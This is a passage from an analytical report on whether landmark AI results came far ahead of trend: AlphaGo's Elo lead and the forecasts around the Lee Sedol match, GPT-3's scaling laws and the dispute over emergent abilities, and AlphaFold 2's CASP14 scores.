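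### Was it a decade ahead of the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reacted to the January announcement with alarm, calling it a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. Since Go masters rely heavily on intuition, he took the result as a sign that fairly simple learning methods could reproduce abilities that had seemed special to the human brain.

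Yudkowsky credited the decade figure to Silver and colleagues, but their claim was different. They wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A prediction of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 is compatible with a win in 2015. The 2014 work is the magazine article that quotes Coulom, who had been asked, after a game against a top professional, about winning without a handicap. Fan Hui was much weaker than a top professional.

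We can estimate the trend lead from the tournament that Silver and colleagues held between Go programs. Crazy Stone, the strongest of AlphaGo's rivals there, had an Elo rating of 1929. AlphaGo was rated 2890 on a single machine and 3140 on a large cluster. Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with one amateur dan, so the cluster version's lead of 1,211 points over Crazy Stone is about 5.3 dan. The Crazy Stone version dates from 2015, so we need to subtract little for the time between the two programs.

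The table converts the gap into years at three rates of improvement. Zen gained four dan in the three years to 2012, or 1.33 a year. Bostrom's figure was one dan a year. From 2012 to 2015, the best programs gained only about one dan in total.

| AlphaGo's hardware | Dan above Crazy Stone | Years at 1.33 dan a year | Years at 1 dan a year | Years at one third of a dan a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
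| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 5.3 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 15.8 |

CPUs are general-purpose processors. The bottom row shows the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. That version was about four or five years early at the faster rates and nearly sixteen years early at the slow one, so Yudkowsky's figure of a decade is right only if the slowdown counts as the trend. The evidence for that is weak because it covers only three years of ranks, which move in whole steps. The longer record is probably a better guide, and it gives a lead of around five years, half of what AI Impacts calls substantial.

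AlphaGo was slightly further ahead of the trend in its match against Lee Sedol. Brundage places Lee at about 3500 on the same scale, which is 6.8 dan above Crazy Stone. Improving at one dan a year, programs would have reached that level in about 2022, six years after AlphaGo did.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed these figures with Cotra and Yudkowsky in 2021, as part of a wider debate about sudden progress in AI. He put the program that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above the programs of 2012, which is close to the gain expected at one stone a year. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the jump look small, and he thought that going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that he was using a stone simply as a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of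 earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo.

Christiano found a larger lead for a later version, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or a lead of 11 years. He deducted at least two years for better hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, but his overall guess was still about ten years. As with AlexNet, much of the departure from the old trend came after the famous result.

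### Hardware, data and staff

In his essay, published just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was impressive but argued that people should first allow for the resources behind it. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs with no GPUs, and Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Facebook's program was the only rival he knew of that definitely used GPUs, up to 64 of them.

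He also noted that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the gap between an amateur and a professional. The weakest version, with one GPU, was only slightly above Crazy Stone and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. In his view, comparing the cluster version with Crazy Stone mixes up how well a program can play on a small budget with how well one can play on a huge budget.

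Brundage also pointed to data and staff. DeepMind had collected a large set of games from KGS, and he thought this might have helped, though he had not checked what data rival programs had learned from. The AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two working on Go at Facebook. Some of them, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were computer Go specialists who used their knowledge in designing the program. A large, expert team ought to make progress, so Brundage thought the result was weaker evidence for the quality of the new ideas than it seemed. He doubted that anyone could tell whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend properly adjusted for all these factors.

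DeepMind's own figures only partly support the claim about hardware. The version with one GPU was unusually weak, probably because a single card was too slow to run both networks, and adding a second GPU raised the rating from 2181 to 2738. Two graphics cards were not exceptional hardware in 2015, and they were enough for a lead of 3.5 dan. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with many more CPUs, added only 278 points, or about 1.2 dan. Christiano also estimated that the extra hardware was worth about one stone.

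DeepMind also removed parts of the program and let it play with the same 48 CPUs:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and fast games | 2890 |
| Policy network and fast games | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Fast games only | 1457 |

Without either network, AlphaGo was much weaker than Crazy Stone despite having more CPUs, so its extra processors helped little until it had networks to run on them. Facebook's program is further evidence that hardware alone was not enough, since it had as many as 64 GPUs and was still only about 5 dan.

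The October 2017 version of AlphaGo weakened the argument about data. It learned from the rules and self-play, without human games, and became stronger than the original AlphaGo within 40 days. The human games may still have let DeepMind reach professional level sooner.

The argument about staff is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows what 15 experts could have done with Crazy Stone. Staffing also affects how foreseeable the result was. The progress of small teams suggested that a win was still years away, but DeepMind's paper of December 2014 showed that Google was now working on the problem, which was a reason to shorten the estimate. The networks did improve play on the same hardware, but part of the five-year lead probably came from Google's decision to put so many people on Go.

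### The recorded odds

On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) asked users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, whether an AI would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but the forecasters didn't know. Their combined forecast rose to 90% after the win was announced in January, and 131 people eventually took part.

One later reader of the chart put the forecast's starting point at about 20%, while Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) puts it at 30%. The forecast stayed below 100% afterwards because people argued over whether the match against Fan counted as official.

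The jump from 20% or 30% to 90% shows that the news surprised the forecasters, but the question covered only 2016. If the chance of a win had been 20% every year, there would have been an even chance of one within about three years, or within about two at 30%. Nobody recorded such yearly odds, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the group may have been much less pessimistic than the phrase "a decade away" implies.

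Forecasts for Lee Sedol's match began after the Fan Hui result became public. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 64% and 65% chance of winning, respectively. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question stayed open until 12 March, by which time AlphaGo had won two games.

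Go players expected Lee to win. In pookpooi's (2017) discussion *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, another member reposted a January 2016 poll in which 71% of voters picked Lee, 19% picked AlphaGo, and 9% called the match too close to predict. The 19% is a share of voters and can't be read as a probability, because someone who thought Lee had a 55% chance would have voted for him just like someone who was certain.

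Brundage, by contrast, thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee. He extended DeepMind's graph of playing strength against hardware to account for the longer thinking time of a real match, and found that the extra time might bring the program close to Lee's level even before any improvements to its design.

The forecasters may have become too confident in AlphaGo once play began. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* shows a forecast of 25%, and Lee won the fourth game. If the games were independent, the forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 91% chance of winning each one (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). One loss is little evidence that this was too high.

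### The dispute over the 20% figure

In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters (people with exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting contests) had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed at the time. A reader looked up the 65% and 64% figures and called the 20% claim false. The difference mattered because Yudkowsky was using AlphaGo as an example of a jump that good forecasters had missed.

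Yudkowsky replied that both websites were open to anyone, and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. Some readers suspected he had confused the match with the earlier Metaculus question, where the forecast had started at about 20%. Yudkowsky doubted this because he remembered betting his own money on the match and advising others to do the same.

At least one forecaster on Good Judgment Open fits his memory. Other users called this person a superforecaster and questioned a forecast of 10%, later lowered to 5%. The forecaster argued that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two of ten against AlphaGo. In chess, computers had needed nine years to get from beating an international master to beating the world champion, and AlphaGo had only five months. The forecaster also relied on commentary by a professional, who said that AlphaGo mistimed its moves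 and would stop improving if it mostly played itself.

Another user objected that DeepMind had chosen the date and offered a million-dollar prize, which it would hardly have done with a 5% chance of winning. The forecaster preferred not to read much into the company's behaviour. In hindsight this was probably the main mistake, because DeepMind, unlike outsiders, could measure how much its program had improved since October.

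One superforecaster gave an estimate of 5%, but that does not show that such views were typical. Yudkowsky's claim about the superforecasters remains unconfirmed because there is no separate average for them. The recorded averages show that forecasters as a group slightly favoured AlphaGo. The larger surprise had come before the Lee match, with the January announcement.

### How others responded

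DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016 but did not release the program. Training had taken about a month on 50 GPUs, and Irpan remarked that the hardware was out of reach for ordinary enthusiasts. Even so, other programs reached professional strength within about a year. In November 2016 a new version of Zen with neural networks won one of three games played without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a former champion of Japan. In March 2017 Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo. In 2018 Facebook released an open-source program that had beaten leading Korean professionals 14-0.

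AlphaGo had improved in the meantime, and its rivals never played it in an official match, so it is unclear exactly when they caught up. In January 2017 it won 60 fast online games against top players without a loss. In May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3-0. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore dates superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs passed the level of human beginners.

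Public attention came much faster than it had for AlexNet. Within a day of the January announcement, Irpan listed articles in the New York Times, Wired and two other outlets. The Good Judgment Open question on the Lee match drew 571 forecasters, compared with an average of 160 for the site's older questions. DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched the match, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

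On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced plans to invest a trillion won, about $860 million, in artificial intelligence over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. Her statement and the date are good evidence that the match affected the announcement. But officials could hardly have designed a five-year programme in two days, and the government had reportedly been planning a national AI research institute before the match. AlphaGo probably sped up the plan and made it easier to justify.

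The evidence for China is less direct. In July 2017, sixteen months after Lee's defeat and two months after Ke's, the State Council published a national plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians and had made more funding possible. They were close to the decision, but as researchers they also stood to gain from government interest in AI. China had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" plan of July 2015, before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so the government would probably have expanded its support in any case. AlphaGo may have affected the timing and size of the 2017 plan, but the dates alone are not enough to show this, because other events may also have influenced it, such as the reports on AI that the White House published in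 October 2016.

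## GPT-3 and the scaling of language models in 2020

Unlike AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to win at one game, GPT-3 was tested on dozens of tasks, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, but about 117 times as many parameters. Most arguments over whether GPT-3 was a surprise are about whether making a known design much bigger should count as one.

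### Predicting text and giving examples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the beginning of a passage, such as "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Its loss on the right token is 0.69 if it gives that token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gives it 5%. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 in which the calculation for each token can draw on the tokens before it. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia.

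To generate text, the computer starts from a prompt written by the user and repeatedly adds a likely next token to the end. In few-shot prompting, the user sets a task by including examples of it in the prompt. The user might write that the capital of France is Paris, the capital of Spain is Madrid and the capital of Lithuania is Vilnius, and then ask for the capital of Brazil, so that the most likely continuation is the answer, Brasília.

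Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit within its 2,048-token limit. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it answered 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% correctly. The last score beat that of the best earlier system, which had been fine-tuned for the test and could look up documents. Larger models also made better use of examples. On LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, examples lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%.

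Other results were weak. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 against a record of 89.0 for a fine-tuned model. It did no better than guessing at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it almost never restored a word spelled backwards.

### The scaling law of January 2020

Four months before GPT-3 appeared, researchers at OpenAI published formulas for how a language model improves as it grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or compute, as long as a shortage of one did not hold back the others. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little. For compute, they found

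*L* = (*C₀* / *C*)^0.050

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C₀* is a constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations per second for a day. The formula assumes that the builders choose the best model size for their compute and have enough text.

This is a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at 1 petaflop/s-day, 2.37 at 10, 2.11 at 100 and 1.88 at 1,000. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

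Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers make a model about five times bigger and train it on only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Newer scaling laws changed the advice within two years. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the independent writer Gwern cited these newer laws as a sign that the largest models of the time had been trained on too little text.

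The scaling law has to fail at some point, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss cannot fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though they thought either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. GPT-3's training used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, not far below that point. This made it a real test of the law, and the model's loss stayed close to the curve.

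### How early GPT-3 was

Under the scaling law, GPT-3's input-adjusted lead was roughly zero, because its loss was about what would be expected from its compute. The law contains no dates, so it can't show how many years early that loss arrived. The Penn Treebank result can't show this either, because Brown and colleagues compare it only with GPT-2's score, and one earlier score isn't enough to establish a trend.

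Model size looks like a much larger break. In February 2020 the biggest comparable language model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion about three and a half months later. But models had already been growing very quickly, as the table shows for three possible starting points:

| Start of the trend | Parameters at the start | Growth per year to February 2020 | GPT-3's trend lead |
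|---|---|---|---|
| First transformer, mid-2017 | 213 million | 5-fold | 1.1 years |
| First GPT model, mid-2018 | about 100 million | 22-fold | 0.5 years |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 11-fold | 0.7 years |

At the GPT-2 rate, for example, a tenfold increase would take almost a year, but the increase to GPT-3 took only a third of a year, a lead of about eight months. The record is short and the dates are approximate, but no reasonable starting point gives a lead near ten years. GPT-3's training compute was even less unusual compared with AI systems of all kinds. It was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned Go without human games.

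Particular abilities changed more abruptly. Brown and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 random problems for each kind of arithmetic, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers. The table shows the percentage correct, with the general knowledge questions for comparison:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
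| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.9 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.3 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 | 71.2 |

The TriviaQA scores rise steadily with model size, but the results from the six smallest models gave little reason to expect the largest to be good at three-digit addition. The large gap between the last two model sizes exaggerates this contrast. Brown and colleagues tested no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so addition may have improved gradually over that range.

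GPT-3 might have memorised the answers to the arithmetic problems it was tested on. To check, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems in two common formats, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. This search would miss a sum described in prose, such as a diet page that adds up the calories in a breakfast. But GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was doing some of the steps of addition.

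These scores show a jump between model sizes, not a jump over time. Nobody had kept a yearly record of how well language models did arithmetic from examples, so we can't calculate how many years ahead of the trend GPT-3 was on this task.

The ability to write convincing news articles also improved gradually with model size. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to distinguish its short news articles from real ones. People were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 60% for the one with 6.7 billion parameters and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%.

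### Does buying more compute count as a discontinuity?

People interested in AI forecasting argued online about how to classify GPT-3. One commenter called it an almost perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had found a scaling law, invested more to test whether it would keep holding, and got the predicted result. The commenter argued that if there was a jump, it was in the investment, which can be forecast separately from the technology.

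This commenter also thought investment was unlikely to jump very far. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the AI projects of the time. Because training compute was growing so fast, even that would put the project just under four years ahead of the trend.

Another commenter replied that sudden investment explained several of the discontinuities in AI Impacts' own collection, and that OpenAI had built a much larger model sooner than the commenter had expected. The commenter added that a model could be on trend in perplexity but far ahead in reasoning or programming, which might matter more. Even so, the commenter agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any strategically important respect.

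As with AlphaGo's hardware, the two commenters were partly answering different questions. The first argued that OpenAI had mostly not found a better method, and the scaling curve is good evidence for that. The second cared more about when progress happened. Judging by the figures for model size, the extra spending brought progress forward by about a year at most.

A later exchange was about whether perplexity was worth forecasting. One participant supposed for the sake of argument that OpenAI had advanced progress on perplexity by two years, and asked why anyone should care. This participant argued that what mattered was GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from examples, and asked who had predicted that in 2018. The defender of trend extrapolation could not name anyone, but replied that people had made very few specific predictions of any kind. The defender also found it suspicious that the ability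 said to have jumped was so hard to measure.

A third participant used sales as an example. A language model earns nothing until it is good enough to sell, and a chart of perplexity does not show which score is good enough. In Go, a forecaster could extend the trend in the programs' Elo ratings to estimate when they would reach the rating of human professionals. The defender answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that its revenue may well grow smoothly afterwards. That is true, but it does not help predict the first sale. A forecaster in 2019 could have estimated GPT-3's loss fairly well, but did not know how low the loss had to be for a model to do arithmetic or write programs.

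### Forecasts and first verdicts

At least one person forecast GPT-3 in detail more than a year before its release. On 21 March 2019, when the largest GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, a member of an online forum correctly predicted that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The forecaster also expected about 400 gigabytes of training text, reasonably close to the 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages that OpenAI prepared.

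Other parts of the forecast were wrong. The forecaster expected OpenAI to train GPT-3 on pictures as well as text, and thought the public would not hear about it until 2021. The forecast gave no probabilities, and its range for the number of parameters was wide. The forecaster also drew attention to the forecast after GPT-3's release, which people with worse guesses had less reason to do. The forecast shows that a well-informed outsider could expect a model of this size, but not how many others did.

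In January 2020, Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". They added that smooth improvements in loss might hide what looked like qualitative changes in ability, but they did not say which abilities would change or at what model size. All ten also helped to write the GPT-3 paper.

Early verdicts outside OpenAI differed sharply. In the days after the paper's release, nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, called it "a disappointing paper". The blogger, who had used GPT-2 extensively, saw GPT-2 as the real advance because it showed how much a bigger transformer could do when people did not yet know, and thought GPT-3 only repeated the point with bigger numbers.

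nostalgebraist also doubted that the examples in a prompt taught the model anything. On one chart of SuperGLUE scores, the first example helped and further ones added little. Arithmetic seemed a strange way to test learning from examples, since anyone who can add does not need to see 50 sums first. Perhaps the model already knew how to add from its training, and the examples only showed it which task to do. nostalgebraist was more impressed by a test in which GPT-3 had to use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition, but Brown and colleagues had tried this only a handful of times.

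Later, nostalgebraist still agreed with most of these criticisms but withdrew the claim that this was almost the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. nostalgebraist now thought it was useful to know what happened at such a scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was "blindsided" when OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a service built around it.

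Gwern reached the opposite conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thought the main news was that performance had kept improving with scale, because this suggested that much larger models would improve further. He also thought GPT-3's creative writing and its ability to learn from a prompt were a leap that the standard tests had largely failed to measure.

Gwern admitted that he was surprised. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and the results of earlier large models had led him to think that returns were already diminishing. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and showed no such slowdown. He was therefore mostly surprised that an existing trend had continued, which nostalgebraist had taken for granted. The two largely agreed about what the charts showed but disagreed about whether it was interesting.

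Gwern also wrote that the continued gains had surprised "most" people, but he had no survey to support this. The published opinion that bigger models were "not the path forward" shows he was not the only doubter.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, several of whom had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022). They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day, which varies far more. Any one task is a tiny part of all the text that a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text hardly changes.

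Their examples include GPT-3's three-digit addition and results from DeepMind's Gopher and a series of Google models that write computer programs. Gopher took a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The Google models improved little over a hundredfold increase in size, but their success rate then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters.

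Ganguli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate abrupt change, so the examples do not show how common it is. They also wrote that performance on most tasks tends to improve as models get larger, and Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth progress on most of the tasks they tested. The examples show, however, that a developer who knows a model's loss in advance may still be wrong about its performance on a particular task.

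### The dispute over emergent abilities

In June 2022 Jason Wei and others described these jumps as "emergent", a term that caught on. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (*Emergence*, 2025). With few-shot prompting, performance stays at the level of guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above it.

Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the choice of metric. In an invented example, a model gives three-digit answers and has the same, independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises from 30% to 60% and then to 90%, the share of answers with all three digits right rises from 3% to 22% and then to 73%. The model improves by equal steps per digit, but a test that accepts only exact answers makes the second gain look much larger than the first.

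One can roughly apply the same reasoning to GPT-3 by taking the cube root of its scores on three-digit addition. The implied accuracy per digit is 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. These figures are crude, because about half of the sums have four digits and a mistake in one digit can affect the next. They suggest that the metric explains only some of the abruptness, because accuracy per digit rose by 10 points over a 54-fold increase in size and then by 23 points with the next doubling.

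Later research has not settled the matter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey since updated with work from 2026, describes an analysis in which the jumps persisted under smoother metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Du and others to define emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This accounts for the fact that a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one, but researchers still have to find the critical loss by experiment.

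The survey also describes a 2026 proposal that the jumps come from chance in training. Developers start training from random weights, which can affect whether the model learns a task. If most copies of a model learn a task either well or hardly at all, a chart with a single model at each size could show a sudden jump, and the jump might appear at a different size if the developers trained the models again.

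In 2025, Sun and Wang questioned whether sharp jumps are common. According to the survey, they analysed two collections of test scores, one covering 1,186 models and the other 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This evidence is much broader than that behind most claims of emergence, which rely on a handful of famous models. It doesn't rule out a jump on a narrower task, such as three-digit addition, because scores on a benchmark that mixes many kinds of question can rise smoothly even if a model learns each kind suddenly.

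Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use the word for sudden jumps in a score and others for any ability that nobody trained the model to have. It also cites the argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come from gradual improvements in using the examples in a prompt, as models get larger, and in following instructions, as they receive additional training.

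The choice of metric affects how well an ability can be forecast. If accuracy per digit rises steadily in small models, a forecaster who measures it may foresee that larger models will give exact answers, while one who measures only exact answers will see almost no progress until a model produces them. A smoother metric doesn't make the change less important, since a person who needs correct sums will still find the small models useless and the large one useful. Such a metric also helps only forecasters who knew beforehand which ability to measure.

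### From a quiet release to ChatGPT

Brown and colleagues posted their GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Gwern recalled that there was no blog post or press campaign, that researchers showed "remarkably little interest", and that much of the commentary was dismissive. He thought GPT-3 deserved far more attention, so he may have exaggerated how little it got. A newsletter on AI safety had covered the paper by 3 June, and nostalgebraist's criticism started a long argument. Still, the audience was small compared with AlphaGo's four years earlier.

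Interest grew that summer, after OpenAI let selected users try GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other programs send it prompts. People shared poems, jokes and computer code that it had written. In December the GPT-3 paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. By then, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the samples had been impressing people for months and researchers were saying they had expected the results. If so, surveys taken that winter would have found far less surprise than surveys taken in May.

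Other organisations took longer to build comparable models. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, far beyond the budget of most academic groups. In 2020 he doubted that many organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. But by February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues could list about ten large language models besides GPT-3, including Gopher, HyperClova from South Korea and Pan Gu from China. That spring, Facebook was preparing to release a large language model to other researchers.

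Mass public response came only with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. Gwern described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with a more convenient website. Earlier in 2022, he had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models directly. He later called this prediction his most important mistake, and wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular ChatGPT would become.

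*Emergence* describes how ChatGPT also surprised AI researchers, some of whom had thought its abilities were a decade away or impossible. Yet few-shot prompting had been public since May 2020, and many of these researchers had seen what GPT-3 could write. Some of ChatGPT's abilities were new, because OpenAI had improved its models since GPT-3. But the surprise probably came late in large part because GPT-3 was harder to use. It often needed a carefully written prompt, while visitors to the ChatGPT website could type an ordinary question.

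## AlphaFold 2 and the protein structure contest of 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds. Most small proteins fold into a particular shape within milliseconds to seconds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. DeepMind's announcement of its result, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives about 180 million known amino acid sequences but only 170,000 measured shapes.

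In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed experimentally that a protein's sequence encodes its shape, though there are exceptions. In principle, a computer could therefore work out the shape from the sequence. But there are too many possible shapes to try them all, about 10^300 for a typical protein by Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 estimate. Simulating the forces between the atoms is also too slow for most proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that such simulations had folded only chains of about 10 to 80 amino acids.

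### The contest and its scores

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), who include CASP's organisers, describe the 2020 round in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Teams usually had three weeks to return a prediction, and 97 groups from 19 countries took part. The organisers received 52 measured structures in time and divided them into 96 pieces for scoring, because a long protein often consists of several compact parts, known as domains.

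Some targets resemble a protein with a known structure, which a program can use as a template. The hardest targets, in the "free modelling" category, have no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University researcher who had entered his own program in the contest, a GDT_TS of 50 indicates roughly the right shape and a score of about 70 means an accurate overall shape. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are right too. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of around 90 competitive with experiment. Even an ideal program would be very unlikely to score 100, because the measured structures contain errors.

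### From the first AlphaFold to the second

Both versions of AlphaFold use a clue from evolution. Suppose the 12th and 85th amino acids in a chain touch each other when the protein folds. If a mutation makes the 12th bulkier, the protein may fold badly unless the 85th becomes smaller. Across many species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together. To find such pairs, a program lines up the sequences of related proteins in a table called a multiple sequence alignment.

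The first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 contest, began by reducing this table to statistics on how strongly each pair of positions changes together. A convolutional network then gave a probability for each possible distance between the two amino acids. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, explains that DeepMind turned these probabilities into a score for the whole protein that was low when the distances were likely. A separate procedure adjusted the chain step by step to lower the score.

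This design had two weaknesses. The network was trained to reduce errors in the distances, but not errors in the final shape. The predicted distances could also contradict each other. For example, the network could predict that two amino acids were each 5 ångströms from a third but 15 ångströms from each other, which is impossible.

In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call the 2020 system "entirely different". It takes in the alignment itself instead of a statistical summary of it. It processes the alignment with attention, the mechanism GPT-3 uses to relate words to each other. For each position, the network computes which other positions and sequences are relevant and draws more information from those.

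The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. A second part, the structure module, converts the result into positions in space and refines them. The program then feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation several times. Because every step from alignment to structure is part of a single trainable calculation, training can adjust every weight to reduce errors in the final shape. The network also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each amino acid.

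Almost all of DeepMind's entries came directly from this automated system. Jumper and colleagues report that manual changes to three predictions raised the average score across all targets by 1.14 points, so human help explains very little of the result.

### The result

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 87.0 on the free modelling targets, not far below its median of 92.4 over all targets. It scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 domains that Jumper and colleagues analysed, and above 70 on 87 of them.

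AlQuraishi writes that AlphaFold 2 had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher. The counts probably differ because DeepMind did not submit predictions for a few targets.

CASP ranks teams by the sum of their z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a team's result on one target lies above the average, according to the Oxford protein informatics blog Blopig. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, compared with 90.8 for the next group, David Baker's at the University of Washington. According to Blopig, AlphaFold 2 averaged about 2.5 per target, and 3.8 on the hardest ones. These figures measure AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals, not how much the best score had improved since 2018.

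Five of its predictions scored below 70. Three were for proteins that form part of a larger complex, and two were for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which can be less precise than X-ray measurements. Other researchers later reanalysed the data for one of the NMR structures and obtained a new structure that matched AlphaFold 2's prediction with a GDT_TS of 89. Their reanalysis used the prediction, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but they found that the prediction fitted the original data better than the first published structure did.

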